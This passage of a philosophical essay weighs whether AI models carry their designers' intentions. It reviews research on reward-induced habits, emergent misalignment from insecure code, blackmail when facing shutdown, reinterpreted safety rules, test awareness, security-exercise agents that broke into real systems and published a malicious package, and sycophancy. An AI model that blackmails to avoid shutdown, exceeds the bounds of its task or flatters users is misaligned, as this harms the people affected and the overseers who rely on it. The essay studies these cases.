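A model that kept trying to finish a cancelled job would be hard to explain by the engineer's intentions. A model can also depart from its designers' intentions without having any goal. In the best-documented case, the models behind ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, which nobody at OpenAI had asked for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how this happened.

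### The goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked the model's answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen by 52 per cent. This didn't seem alarming at the time. Mentions of goblins increased again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced most of them to Nerdy, a personality that users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins.

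This is partly explained by the instructions in every Nerdy conversation, which told the model to use language playfully and enjoy the strangeness of the world. But OpenAI had also trained its models to take on the personality, using reinforcement learning that rewarded a suitably nerdy style. When the company compared answers to the same task with and without creature words, the Nerdy reward tended to be higher for answers with them in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

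A slight preference like this can grow into a habit. Suppose a model writes two equally good explanations of gravity, and the one that mentions a goblin scores 8 while the other scores 7. Training then makes everything in the higher-scoring explanation a little more likely, including the goblin. Over thousands of comparisons, most other words appear about as often in low-scoring answers as in high-scoring ones, so their gains and losses roughly cancel out, but goblins become more common because they are usually in the answer that scores higher. Researchers have mostly discussed such pressures informally, but Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which of them make a trait more common.

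OpenAI gave the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. The company thinks a feedback loop then spread the habit further. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for fine-tuning, and the examples for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. That model never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding product to prevent such mentions.

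Nobody intended the model's habit of mentioning goblins, and OpenAI says it gave the high rewards for it unknowingly. But the company's choices almost certainly caused the habit. The reward favoured mentions of creatures, and the habit grew as training went on, although OpenAI doesn't report the cleanest test, which would be training a second model without the reward. OpenAI rewarded playfulness on purpose and in doing so unknowingly rewarded goblins, much as Davidson's man turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a prowler.

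Mentioning goblins does not appear to have been a goal of the model. If we ask Anscombe's question "Why?" about a goblin in an answer about tax, the answer is a cause, like "because I was startled", rather than a reason for acting. The habit is like that of a person who says "basically" in every sentence without intending to. A model with that goal might steer conversations towards goblins, or mention them under another name when its instructions ruled them out, but OpenAI describes no such behaviour.

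The goblins are therefore a problem for the strong form of the carrier view, but not for the more modest claim that the only intentions involved are people's. They are an unintended side effect, like the delay a speed bump causes to ambulances, though they were harder to foresee.

The goblins appeared because the reward measured something slightly different from what OpenAI wanted. Companies try to avoid such gaps by writing down what they want in long documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and having a model judge answers against the rules. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that this method adds another gap. In one of their examples, a chatbot says melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggests trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. Given only a rule against regulated advice, Claude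 Haiku 5.5 judged that the answer broke it. Given the whole Model Spec, which contains the same rule, it found no violation.

Liao and colleagues found that the inconsistency grew with the number of rules in every model they tested, and that it nearly always made the judge more lenient. A designer who adds a rule may therefore weaken the others without changing them. Training the judge and writing clearer rules both helped. The study looked at the judging rather than at models trained on the judgements, so we don't know how much of this leniency ends up in a finished model.

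### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

A habit of mentioning goblins is at least close to the playfulness that OpenAI wanted. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes a much larger gap between what people trained a model to do and what they got.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant replies with code containing a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, and did so more than 80 per cent of the time. It also changed in conversations unrelated to programming. When asked for its philosophical thoughts about AI, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave people. It suggested to a user who was fed up with her husband that she hire a hitman.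 On a set of eight such questions, 20 per cent of its answers were harmful or hostile, compared with none before the fine-tuning. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 per cent.

Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. Their most informative control experiment used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it to be insecure, for instance to teach a class. Models trained on these examples showed no similar hostility.

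The code was the same, so it can't have caused the change by itself, but it implied different things about whoever was writing it. An assistant that gives a teacher a flawed program on request is being helpful, while one that slips the same flaw into an unsuspecting person's work is careless or malicious. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that both the content of the examples and the assistant's apparent intent in them matter.

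This doesn't require the model to have intentions. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing can already write as many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Training could make the flawed code likely by changing only how the model handles code, or by strengthening whatever makes it write like a malicious character in general. Some direct evidence supports the second explanation. Wang and colleagues, cited by Betley and colleagues, looked inside such models and found a pattern of activity they named a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthened this pattern, which then appeared in response to unrelated questions.

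In another experiment, researchers told GPT-4o to be evil and asked it to continue number sequences. It often answered with numbers such as 666. The researchers then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4o on the sequences. This training data was almost entirely numbers and contained no harmful advice, but the new copy also gave hostile answers, mostly to questions formatted like the training examples.

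If nobody wrote the hostile character, it presumably came from the pretraining text. The effect also appeared in a model that had been pretrained but not trained as an assistant, so it doesn't depend on assistant training. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, is more optimistic about the influence of pretraining, saying that human writing gives models a fairly innate understanding of human values. In either case, much of a model's character comes from people who were neither its designers nor its users. The carrier view counts the intentions of makers, owners and users, so it doesn't account for the influence of a novelist who wrote about a robot uprising in 1985 with no intention of affecting a chatbot.

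The hostile answers are not evidence of a hostile goal. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal. A model that writes that AI should rule the world but offers a sensible recipe when asked about dinner isn't pursuing power in any way we can observe. Even after the training, four out of five of GPT-4o's answers were unobjectionable. The researchers chose the questions and used another model to grade the answers, and they accept that such tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

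The effect was also easier to undo than a settled aim might be. Wang and colleagues found that it appeared only when at least three-quarters of the code examples were insecure, and that further training on a smaller number of harmless examples notably reduced it.

### Teaching a model the reasons

Designers can also make use of this tendency to generalise. If 6,000 bad examples can change a model's behaviour far outside programming, the right good examples might do the same. Researchers at Anthropic looked for such examples after finding that its earlier Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, a model working as an email assistant learns that the employee about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can try to blackmail him.

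In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first tried to reduce misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4 by fine-tuning it on examples of good behaviour. They generated scenarios much like those in three tests of misbehaviour, and selected about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. Training on these transcripts reduced the model's average rate of misbehaviour on the tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then produced new transcripts with added instructions that led the assistant to discuss its values, and deleted those instructions before training. Training on the new transcripts reduced the rate to about 3 per cent. The assistant behaved well in both sets, but was more likely to explain why in the second.

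Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the user faces a dilemma and the assistant only gives advice reduced misbehaviour to about 1 per cent. Achieving the same result with scenarios resembling the tests took about 85 million tokens. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models on stories about AIs that behave well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

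Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehaviour arose because Anthropic had taught its models how to behave in conversation but not when working alone with tools. In their view, when a model read an email about its own shutdown, it continued the text as it would a dramatic story, and AIs in such stories often behave badly. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

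This is some of the best evidence for the carrier view in the literature on training. People wrote down how they wanted a model to act, and it came closer to acting that way in situations that the training did not resemble. But they had to find out by trial and error which texts would have this effect, and the plainest demonstrations of what they wanted were among the least effective. They also didn't write most of the text themselves. For the advice conversations, Claude drafted the scenarios and answers, then rewrote the answers to fit the constitution. Without that rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

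Successful training also can't settle whether a model is an agent, since people get many of their aims from others too. If training worked perfectly, a model that carried its designers' aims and one that had adopted them as its own might behave exactly alike. Their behavior would differ only where training had failed.

### The same cheese, two different values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested why good examples may fail to convey an intention in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They fine-tuned two copies of a small model on identical conversations in which the assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone could prefer cream cheese because it is cheap, because it is American or because it tastes better, and the conversations don't include the reason.

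Before this fine-tuning, the researchers had trained each copy on a different set of documents, a stage called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. One set explained the cheese preferences by the value of affordability, and the other by a liking for American things. After fine-tuning on the same cheese conversations, the first copy tended to prefer affordable art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American opinions on economics and culture.

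The team then tried the method on dilemmas in which a model learns that its company may replace it and can do harm to prevent this. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning on good conversations cut misbehaviour from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. Neither stage alone reduced it nearly as much. The midtraining documents gave specific guidance on self-preservation, the kind of failure being tested. In one of the models, enough ordinary fine-tuning with written reasoning worked about as well.

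When the documents contained only rules, models sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify the harmful act it was meant to prevent. One model did this in 20 per cent of cases. More detailed rules without reasons reduced the rate to 12 per cent, while explaining the reasons for the rules reduced it to 2 per cent.

The cheese experiment shows that training examples that match the designers' intention may or may not convey it to a model. Both copies of the model trained on examples that all matched what the designers wanted, but what each copy learned from them depended on what it had read earlier. A developer who looked only at the cheese conversations could not have predicted which kind of car either copy would prefer.

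### Where the effects fade

OpenAI had tried a related method and published discouraging results in March 2026. Its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. OpenAI trained one version on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action in a dilemma, another on the same number about AIs that choose the wrong one, and the third on neither set. It then trained all three on mathematics, programming and general reasoning.

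On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the versions ranked as expected, with the one trained on good examples doing best and the one trained on bad examples doing worst. In ordinary conversation, this order mostly disappeared. The two versions trained on documents about AI dilemmas did at least as well as the third on every test. They did substantially better on two tests, and on one of those the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs behaved best. On tasks where the models had to act, all three averaged about the same.

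OpenAI has no good explanation, but suggests that any documents about such failures might make the failures more salient to the model, so that later training corrects them more easily. If so, the subject of the documents influenced the models more than the intention behind the documents did.

OpenAI's results don't flatly contradict Anthropic's. OpenAI used fictional cases and left out safety training to isolate their effect. Li and colleagues used documents explaining what a particular model should do and why, and found that these achieved little without later fine-tuning on good conversations. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning was also meant to make the model harmless. An intention survives later training more easily when that training has the same aim. Companies also train models extensively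 on programming tasks that reward only working code, and OpenAI's experiment may be the better guide to the effects of that training.

Kutasov and colleagues also report that training on scenarios like the tests improved scores on those tests but not on separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, hardly ever resorted to blackmail, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Jack Lindsey gave a similar assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), written for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. Lindsey wrote that alignment training often fails to generalise well, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

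The evidence is more encouraging for failures that researchers already know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods against ten such failures that people had chosen, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used and on models more than four times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

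Somebody has to notice a failure before anyone can build a benchmark for it, and nobody had thought to test for goblins. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that no developer can put a model in every situation it might meet. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. OpenAI found that models especially prone to reasoning about tests respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they know someone is checking.

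### Models that entered real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The models' task was to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's computers.

The exercises had several setup mistakes. The model was told it had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open. The instructions also didn't list which systems the model could attack. Anthropic had deliberately switched off its usual safeguards, as is normal in such tests. However, the misconfiguration doesn't fully explain the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos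 5 internet access. The model took unauthorised actions on the live internet in that test too.

The worst of the four incidents also involved Claude Mythos 5. The model published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Throughout, the model wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed each result the model had received, in isolation, to fresh copies of the same model, which judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the exercise, the model had clearly said this about only 1 per cent. It mostly described the results as part of the simulation, and when security scanners picked up its package, it treated them as scripted actors.

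Anthropic also replayed parts of the exercise with altered evidence. At the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, it wrote that the internet might be real in about 11 per cent of replays, and in about 88 per cent when the signs that it was real were stronger. It went ahead with the plan in about 45 per cent of replays either way. A line stating outright that the computer it was contacting was live on the public internet did stop it from publishing the package as planned, though it sometimes then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

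The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed this was allowed because the company shared a name with the fictional target. An unreleased research model tested whether the internet was real and concluded it was on a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most replays it carried on.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) first disclosed three of the cases in July. At the time, the company thought they were closer to operational failures, since the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. By September it had decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed, and it attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*,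 the blogger thezvi relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic's letter to Congress, which it later walked back, had blamed a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals".

Misaligned goals and a misconfigured connection aren't the only possible explanations. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide anything, so misaligned goals may well be the wrong explanation. But a misconfigured connection doesn't explain why a model that could recognise a real system 79 per cent of the time did so only 1 per cent of the time.

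Anthropic also couldn't find a single cause in training, whereas OpenAI had found one for the goblins. Biased reasoning appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but it didn't become more common as training went on, so the rewards don't seem to have encouraged it directly. More alignment training reduced it. In a simulated version of the exercise, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.

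The models' goal came from people, as defenders of the carrier view can point out, because someone had told the models to find the secret. But whoever wrote the exercise also meant the attack to stay inside it, and the models did not keep to that limit. When one route failed, Claude Mythos 5 tried others for hours, as it would have to do to succeed at any hard task. This is half of the evidence that would count against the modest carrier view, since the model found new ways round obstacles but was pursuing a goal that people had given it.

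### Results that would favour or count against the carrier view

The carrier view gains support when designers correctly predict, from what they intended, how a model will behave in a new situation. The cheese experiment is a small success of this kind, because changing the explanation changed the model's preferences about cars and clothes in the direction the researchers wanted. The same result in a large model after months of training on other tasks would be stronger evidence. The view also gains some support when researchers can trace an unwanted trait to a particular reward and get rid of it by removing that reward, because the trait is then a side effect of something people chose.

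A single surprising act, however alarming, is weak evidence against the view. The evidence would be stronger if a model worked towards the same unwanted result in unrelated tasks and by different means, even when this interfered with its assigned work. It would be stronger still if the model continued after developers had removed the rewards and examples that seemed to explain the behaviour. None of the cases here comes close to this. The goblins were one repeated habit, the insecure-code models showed no consistent aim, and the models in the security exercises worked only on their exercises.

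A goal can be a system's own even if we know where it came from, just as a guide dog's appetite is its own even though we can say where the dog got it. What the system does when people stop supporting the goal matters more. Anthropic came close to testing this when it inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in bounds. Claude Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three more steps since the reminder.

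Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. Explaining it may not require a goal, because a language model continues the text in front of it, and by that stage most of the text was the model's own work on the plan. To test this, researchers could cancel the exercise, clear the old work from the model's text, and give it an unrelated job. If only momentum had kept the model going, it should do the new job and never return to the old one.

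## Whether artefacts shape their users as much as users shape them

The media scholar John Culkin summed up Marshall McLuhan's ideas in 1967 by writing that we shape our tools and afterwards they shape us. The claim that tools shape us "as much" as we shape them could mean several things, though people often repeat Culkin's line as if the two influences were equal.

Suppose a person asks a chatbot about a job in another city, turns the job down, and then clicks a button to say the answer was helpful. If the developers use the click in training, the person and the chatbot have influenced each other, but unequally. The person has lost a job, while the click has changed a later model's parameters by amounts too small to notice. More training may swamp the click's effect within weeks, but the person may stay in the same city for life. Developers who regret a change can go back to a saved copy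 of the model, but the person can't take the job once the employer has hired someone else. The person may also have clicked in order to improve the chatbot, and it is much less clear that the chatbot aimed to keep anyone at home.

An influence can be large without being lasting, and it can be permanent without anyone aiming at it. Most experiments measure only size.

### The sight of a gun

Latour thought that picking up a gun could turn a wish to injure into a wish to kill. Psychologists have spent more than fifty years testing a related claim, that merely seeing a weapon makes people more aggressive. Kennedy (2024), in *Weapons effect*, describes the first experiment, which Leonard Berkowitz and Anthony LePage ran in 1967 with 100 male students. Each student received either one or seven electric shocks from a peer and could then give shocks in return. Some had guns on the table in front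 of them and others had badminton racquets, supposedly left over from another study. The students who had received seven shocks and could see the guns gave the most shocks in return.

Later experiments gave mixed results. In Sweden in 1975, Ann Frodi found that schoolboys who saw weapons gave more shocks whether or not they were angry, but Arnold Buss and colleagues repeated the original procedure faithfully and found no effect.

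The latest meta-analysis on this question, published in 2018 by Arlin James Benjamin, Sven Kepes and Brad Bushman, pools the results of 78 studies with 7,668 participants. Its simple averages suggest that weapons increase aggressive thoughts, the tendency to see hostility in others, and aggressive behaviour, but not anger. But researchers and journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that finds nothing, so a simple average is usually too high. Statisticians try to correct for this, for instance by checking whether the smallest studies report suspiciously large effects. After correction, the results for aggressive thoughts and perceived hostility held up fairly well. For behaviour, Benjamin (2019) wrote that the corrected estimates varied widely but tended to be negligible.

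The first version of the meta-analysis, published online in 2017, had reached a firmer conclusion. According to Retraction Watch's *After losing two video game-violence papers, co-author’s weapons paper is flagged* (2017), the psychologist Joseph Hilgard asked for the data and found an error in how the team had combined results. The team then found a separate coding mistake. In the corrected version, pictures of weapons have a larger average effect than real weapons. Benjamin told Retraction Watch that there was no easy explanation for this. The result is awkward for the view that the effect comes from the gun itself.

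Benjamin also compared experiments by researchers who had trained or worked with Berkowitz to those by everyone else, using only conditions in which someone had strongly provoked the participants. In *Research Confidential* (2018), Benjamin reported an average effect of 0.51 standard deviations for the first group and 0.19 for the second, with a margin of error that included zero. (A standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another.) This analysis was preliminary, but Benjamin had run weapons experiments and had believed in the effect for years, so the change of mind carries some weight. *The interaction of mere exposure to weapons and provocation* (2021) tested the original claim further, but the result was inconclusive because the test could use only three published studies.

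The book chapter *The Weapons Effect* maintains that seeing a weapon can increase aggression even in unprovoked people, and even if the weapon is a toy. This claim is hard to reconcile with the corrected averages for behaviour.

We know even less about the effects of long exposure to guns. *Exposure to Firearms May Not Elicit Aggressive Reactions* (Ridge, Hawk and McCombs, 2022) surveyed visitors to gun shows and found that those with permits to carry a concealed weapon had fewer aggressive thoughts. The paper suggests that people get used to guns. But calm people may be more likely to apply for a permit, which a survey cannot rule out as an experiment could, if researchers chose at random who saw a gun.

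Latour's example was about holding a gun rather than seeing one. *Wielding a gun increases judgments of others as holding guns* reports a randomised trial in which people held either a gun or a neutral object while judging whether others were armed. The trial did not replicate an earlier finding on the original measure of bias, but it did find an effect on accuracy and speed. Misjudging what a stranger is holding is not the change of goal that Latour described, though it could have terrible consequences.

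### Writing with a biased assistant

There is better evidence that AI systems change what their users think. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in March 2026 by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, describes two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about a public question while an AI assistant suggested sentence completions that always favoured one side. The questions included the death penalty, standardised tests and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

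Afterwards, participants' own opinions had moved towards the assistant's by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that this happened even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. Most participants didn't notice that the assistant was biased or that it had influenced them. Reading similar suggestions as a fixed text had a weaker effect. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference.

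A suggestion can influence even someone who rejects it, and *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible mechanism. People who write alone search their memories for something to say, while people who write with an assistant spend more of their time evaluating and developing its suggestions. For example, someone writing about the death penalty might spend a minute working out what is wrong with a suggested sentence about deterrence, when they might otherwise have remembered a wrongful conviction in the news.

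The result also agrees with an earlier experiment by Maurice Jakesch, in which more than 1,500 people answered "Is social media good for society?" Participants with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that they were also more likely to say they held that opinion.

In both projects the researchers made the assistant biased on purpose, so the results show how much a biased assistant can change people's opinions, but little about how strongly commercial products influence them. The researchers also asked for people's opinions soon after the writing. A half-point shift would be substantial if it lasted for years, but these results can't rule out that it faded within days.

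Warnings may work better when people can see that a machine is trying to persuade them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans in which ChatGPT tried, over three rounds of conversation, to talk people out of a mistaken view about economics. ChatGPT was less persuasive with participants who had first read that its training data favoured the political party they opposed. Such a warning gives people a reason to distrust a speaker, but someone who is finishing their own sentence may not feel that anyone else is speaking.

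### A bias that grows as it passes between people and AI

Most studies measure influence between users and artefacts in only one direction. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) measured it in both directions, using the same unit.

Glickman and Sharot showed 50 people groups of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. They then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65 per cent of new groups as more sad. Next, other people did the task, and after each answer they saw the network's classification and could change their answer. These people had answered "more sad" 50 per cent of the time before they saw any of the network's classifications.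 Once they began seeing them, the share of "more sad" among their first answers rose to 56 per cent on average and 61 per cent by the final block of trials. They gave these first answers before seeing how the network had classified that group of faces.

The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. Suppose 53 out of 100 answers are "sad", and nothing about the faces helps to predict which. A network that guesses "sad" every time will match 53 of them, and no other strategy does better. When Glickman and Sharot trained a network on random answers with this slight tilt, it classified every group as sad. When the answers were accurate but had the same tilt, its bias was only 3 percentage points.

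In the main experiment, a 3-point bias in people became a 15-point bias in the network. People then took on about two-fifths of the network's bias on average, and about three-quarters by the end. On this task, people influenced the network more than it influenced them, though its influence on them was still growing when the experiment stopped.

Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but this experiment tested only part of it, because nobody trained a second network on the answers of people the first had influenced. A second network might have exaggerated the bias further, or people might have noticed that something was wrong. When people did the task alone, their initial bias faded after the first block.

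Replacing the network with human participants removed the effect. People changed their answers 33 per cent of the time when the network disagreed with them, but only 11 per cent when another person did. Part of this difference came from the label, since participants who believed that other people's answers came from an AI changed their own 32 per cent of the time. This is probably relevant to Gell's theory of how people treat things they take to be agents, because participants deferred more when they thought they were dealing with a machine.

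Another experiment used moving dots in place of faces. Participants estimated what percentage of the dots were moving to the right, while working with simple programs that followed fixed rules. One program exaggerated the percentage by about 25 points. People's own estimates drifted by about 2 points in the same direction, even though they gave each estimate before seeing the program's. An accurate program improved people's estimates by a comparable amount, so an artefact can also make its users better at a task. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two influences were equally strong.

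The program followed a fixed rule, so it could not try to influence anyone. It had no information about how people were responding and no way to adjust to them, yet it changed their judgement without their noticing. This is the simplest form of what Verbeek calls mediation, which does not require the artefact to have an aim.

### Chatbot words in human speech

Researchers have also found traces of chatbots in how people write and talk. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues examined 15 million biomedical abstracts and looked for words that suddenly became more common after the release of ChatGPT, such as "delves". They estimated in 2025 that at least 13.5 per cent of the abstracts from 2024 had passed through a language model. But this is mainly evidence that scientists use chatbots to write, because an author who pastes in a paragraph containing "delves" may never use the word in conversation.

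Speech is a better test than writing of whether ChatGPT changes how people use language. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development analysed recordings of academic talks on YouTube and of conversational podcasts. They found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, including "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after its release.

These are correlations, though their timing is suggestive. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that a chatbot helped write, and others may have picked up "delve" from colleagues who had never used one. A word can also become fashionable for reasons unrelated to computers. To establish that chatbots change how people talk, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use one for a few months and then record their unscripted conversation.

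If chatbots did spread these words, they had first learned them from people. "Delve" was in the human-written text that developers used for training, and something in that training made it more common in the models' answers than in ordinary English. Transcripts of the new talks can then become training text for the next models, and none of this requires anyone to care how often people say "delve".

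### Flattering chatbots and the update OpenAI withdrew

A similar loop can affect more important things than vocabulary. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it tends to agree with users or praise them whether or not they deserve it. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models in a study published in *Science* in March 2026. The Transmitter reports that the models affirmed users' positions nearly 50 per cent more often than people did. Participants in the study trusted flattering answers more, were more likely to want to use the model again, and often described the flattering models as objective or fair.

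According to the summary in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, flattery also made participants less willing to take responsibility and to repair a conflict with another person. After someone shouts at their sister over the phone, a friend might suggest apologising. If a flattering chatbot instead tells them they had every right to be upset, they may not call back, and they may well rate the chatbot higher than the friend.

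OpenAI saw the effect such ratings can have after it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users soon posted examples of the model praising absurd business plans and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. On 28 April, OpenAI began replacing the update with an earlier version.

In an explanation that May, the company said it had added a new reward based on users' feedback from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's answers. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the new reward seems to have weakened the influence of the main one, which had been keeping flattery in check. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer when they read it, so it doesn't measure how the business plan turned out.

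OpenAI had tested the update, and the results of its standard evaluations and a small user trial looked good. Some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It released the update because users seemed to like the model, when it should have treated their approval as a warning.

Neither OpenAI nor its users planned this. OpenAI wanted answers that people would find more useful, and users who clicked thumbs-up wanted to mark a single answer as good. As with the goblins, a reward made a trait more common than anyone had intended, but this trait affected the people whose ratings had helped produce it.

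The evidence for the loop is incomplete. We know from OpenAI's account that ratings helped make the model more flattering, and from the experiments that people like and trust flattery. We can reasonably infer that training a new model on ratings from users the updated model had flattered would have made the problem worse, but OpenAI withdrew the update before that could happen. OpenAI had also changed several other things at the same time, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

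A loop could also form within one conversation, without any further training. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes an argument by Dohnány and colleagues that a user's belief and a chatbot's agreement can strengthen each other. For example, a user might say that their neighbours may be spying on them. If the chatbot agrees that this sounds worrying, the user may next say that the neighbours *are* spying, which gives the chatbot a more definite claim to agree with.

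### Which side aims at the change

OpenAI restored the exact parameters of the old version of GPT-4o within days, but it could not reverse the effects the newer version had already had on users, of whom there were about 500 million a week at the time. For example, restoring the old version would not give someone back a job they had quit on the newer version's advice.

Whether people and models influence each other equally depends on what we measure. People have by far the larger influence on what a model is like, since everything in it comes from procedures they chose and data they collected. A model's measured influence on any one person is modest, such as half a point on a five-point scale. But one version of a model can reach hundreds of millions of people, and they can't be restored to an earlier state from a saved copy, as a model can. Hardly any of the experiments show how long the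 changes in people last.

The clearest difference is that people can set out to change an artefact, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the update, and can notice when the attempt has failed and try something else. None of these studies shows an AI system doing this to people. The program that exaggerated the number of moving dots could not have done so. Researchers had told the biased writing assistants which opinions to push, and ChatGPT argued about economics because it had been instructed to persuade.

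Companies could give such instructions too. *Playing with the dials of belief* argues that providers could shift many people's beliefs by adjusting how their assistants behave, and that outsiders have little means of telling when they do. For example, making an assistant more hopeful in political conversations might reduce anger about policing among people who had good reason to be angry. If a company intended that effect, the carrier view would describe the case well. But the company might only want a more cheerful product, and then the political effect would be unintended.

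A learned system could in principle aim at changing its users without being instructed to. The causal test for agents that Kenton and colleagues proposed suggests how to check. If users had disliked flattery, training on their ratings would have produced a blunter model. This shows that the training process was directed at approval, but not that the finished model is. Researchers could give the finished model users on whom flattery backfires, tell it so, and see whether it changes its approach. A model that kept flattering them would be acting out of habit, while one that became frank because frankness now won them over would more plausibly be aiming at something. Researchers would still have to check that it wasn't just following an instruction to be helpful.

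### Measuring both directions together

A study of mutual influence would have to let both the users and the model change. Researchers could recruit several thousand people and assign them at random to three groups for six months. One group would use a model whose parameters stay fixed. Another would use a copy that researchers retrain weekly on that group's ratings and conversations. The third would use no AI.

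Each week, the people and the models would answer the same questions, perhaps about the death penalty and about groups of faces. If a model starts two points away from its users on a five-point scale, researchers can record how far each moves towards the other. They would use the fixed model to measure how much people change when the model can't, and the retrained model to test whether a feedback loop adds to that change. They would also retrain another copy on the ratings and writing of people who never see its answers, to measure how much people change a model that can't influence them.

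To measure how long the effects last, the researchers would take the models away and question everyone again three and twelve months later. They could also switch some users of the retrained model to its original version halfway through, to see whether this reverses any of the effects on them. The hardest part would be getting a meaningful opinion from the models, since rewording a question can change a model's answer. The researchers would have to ask each question in many ways, and should probably do the same with the people.

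## What follows for responsibility and moral standing

If a flattering chatbot encourages someone to stop taking their medication and they end up in hospital, their family will want to know who is to blame. The developers didn't want this to happen and never saw the conversation. The philosopher Andreas Matthias thought that nobody is to blame for some harms of this kind.

### Matthias's argument

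*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that responsibility requires control. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives based on those facts.

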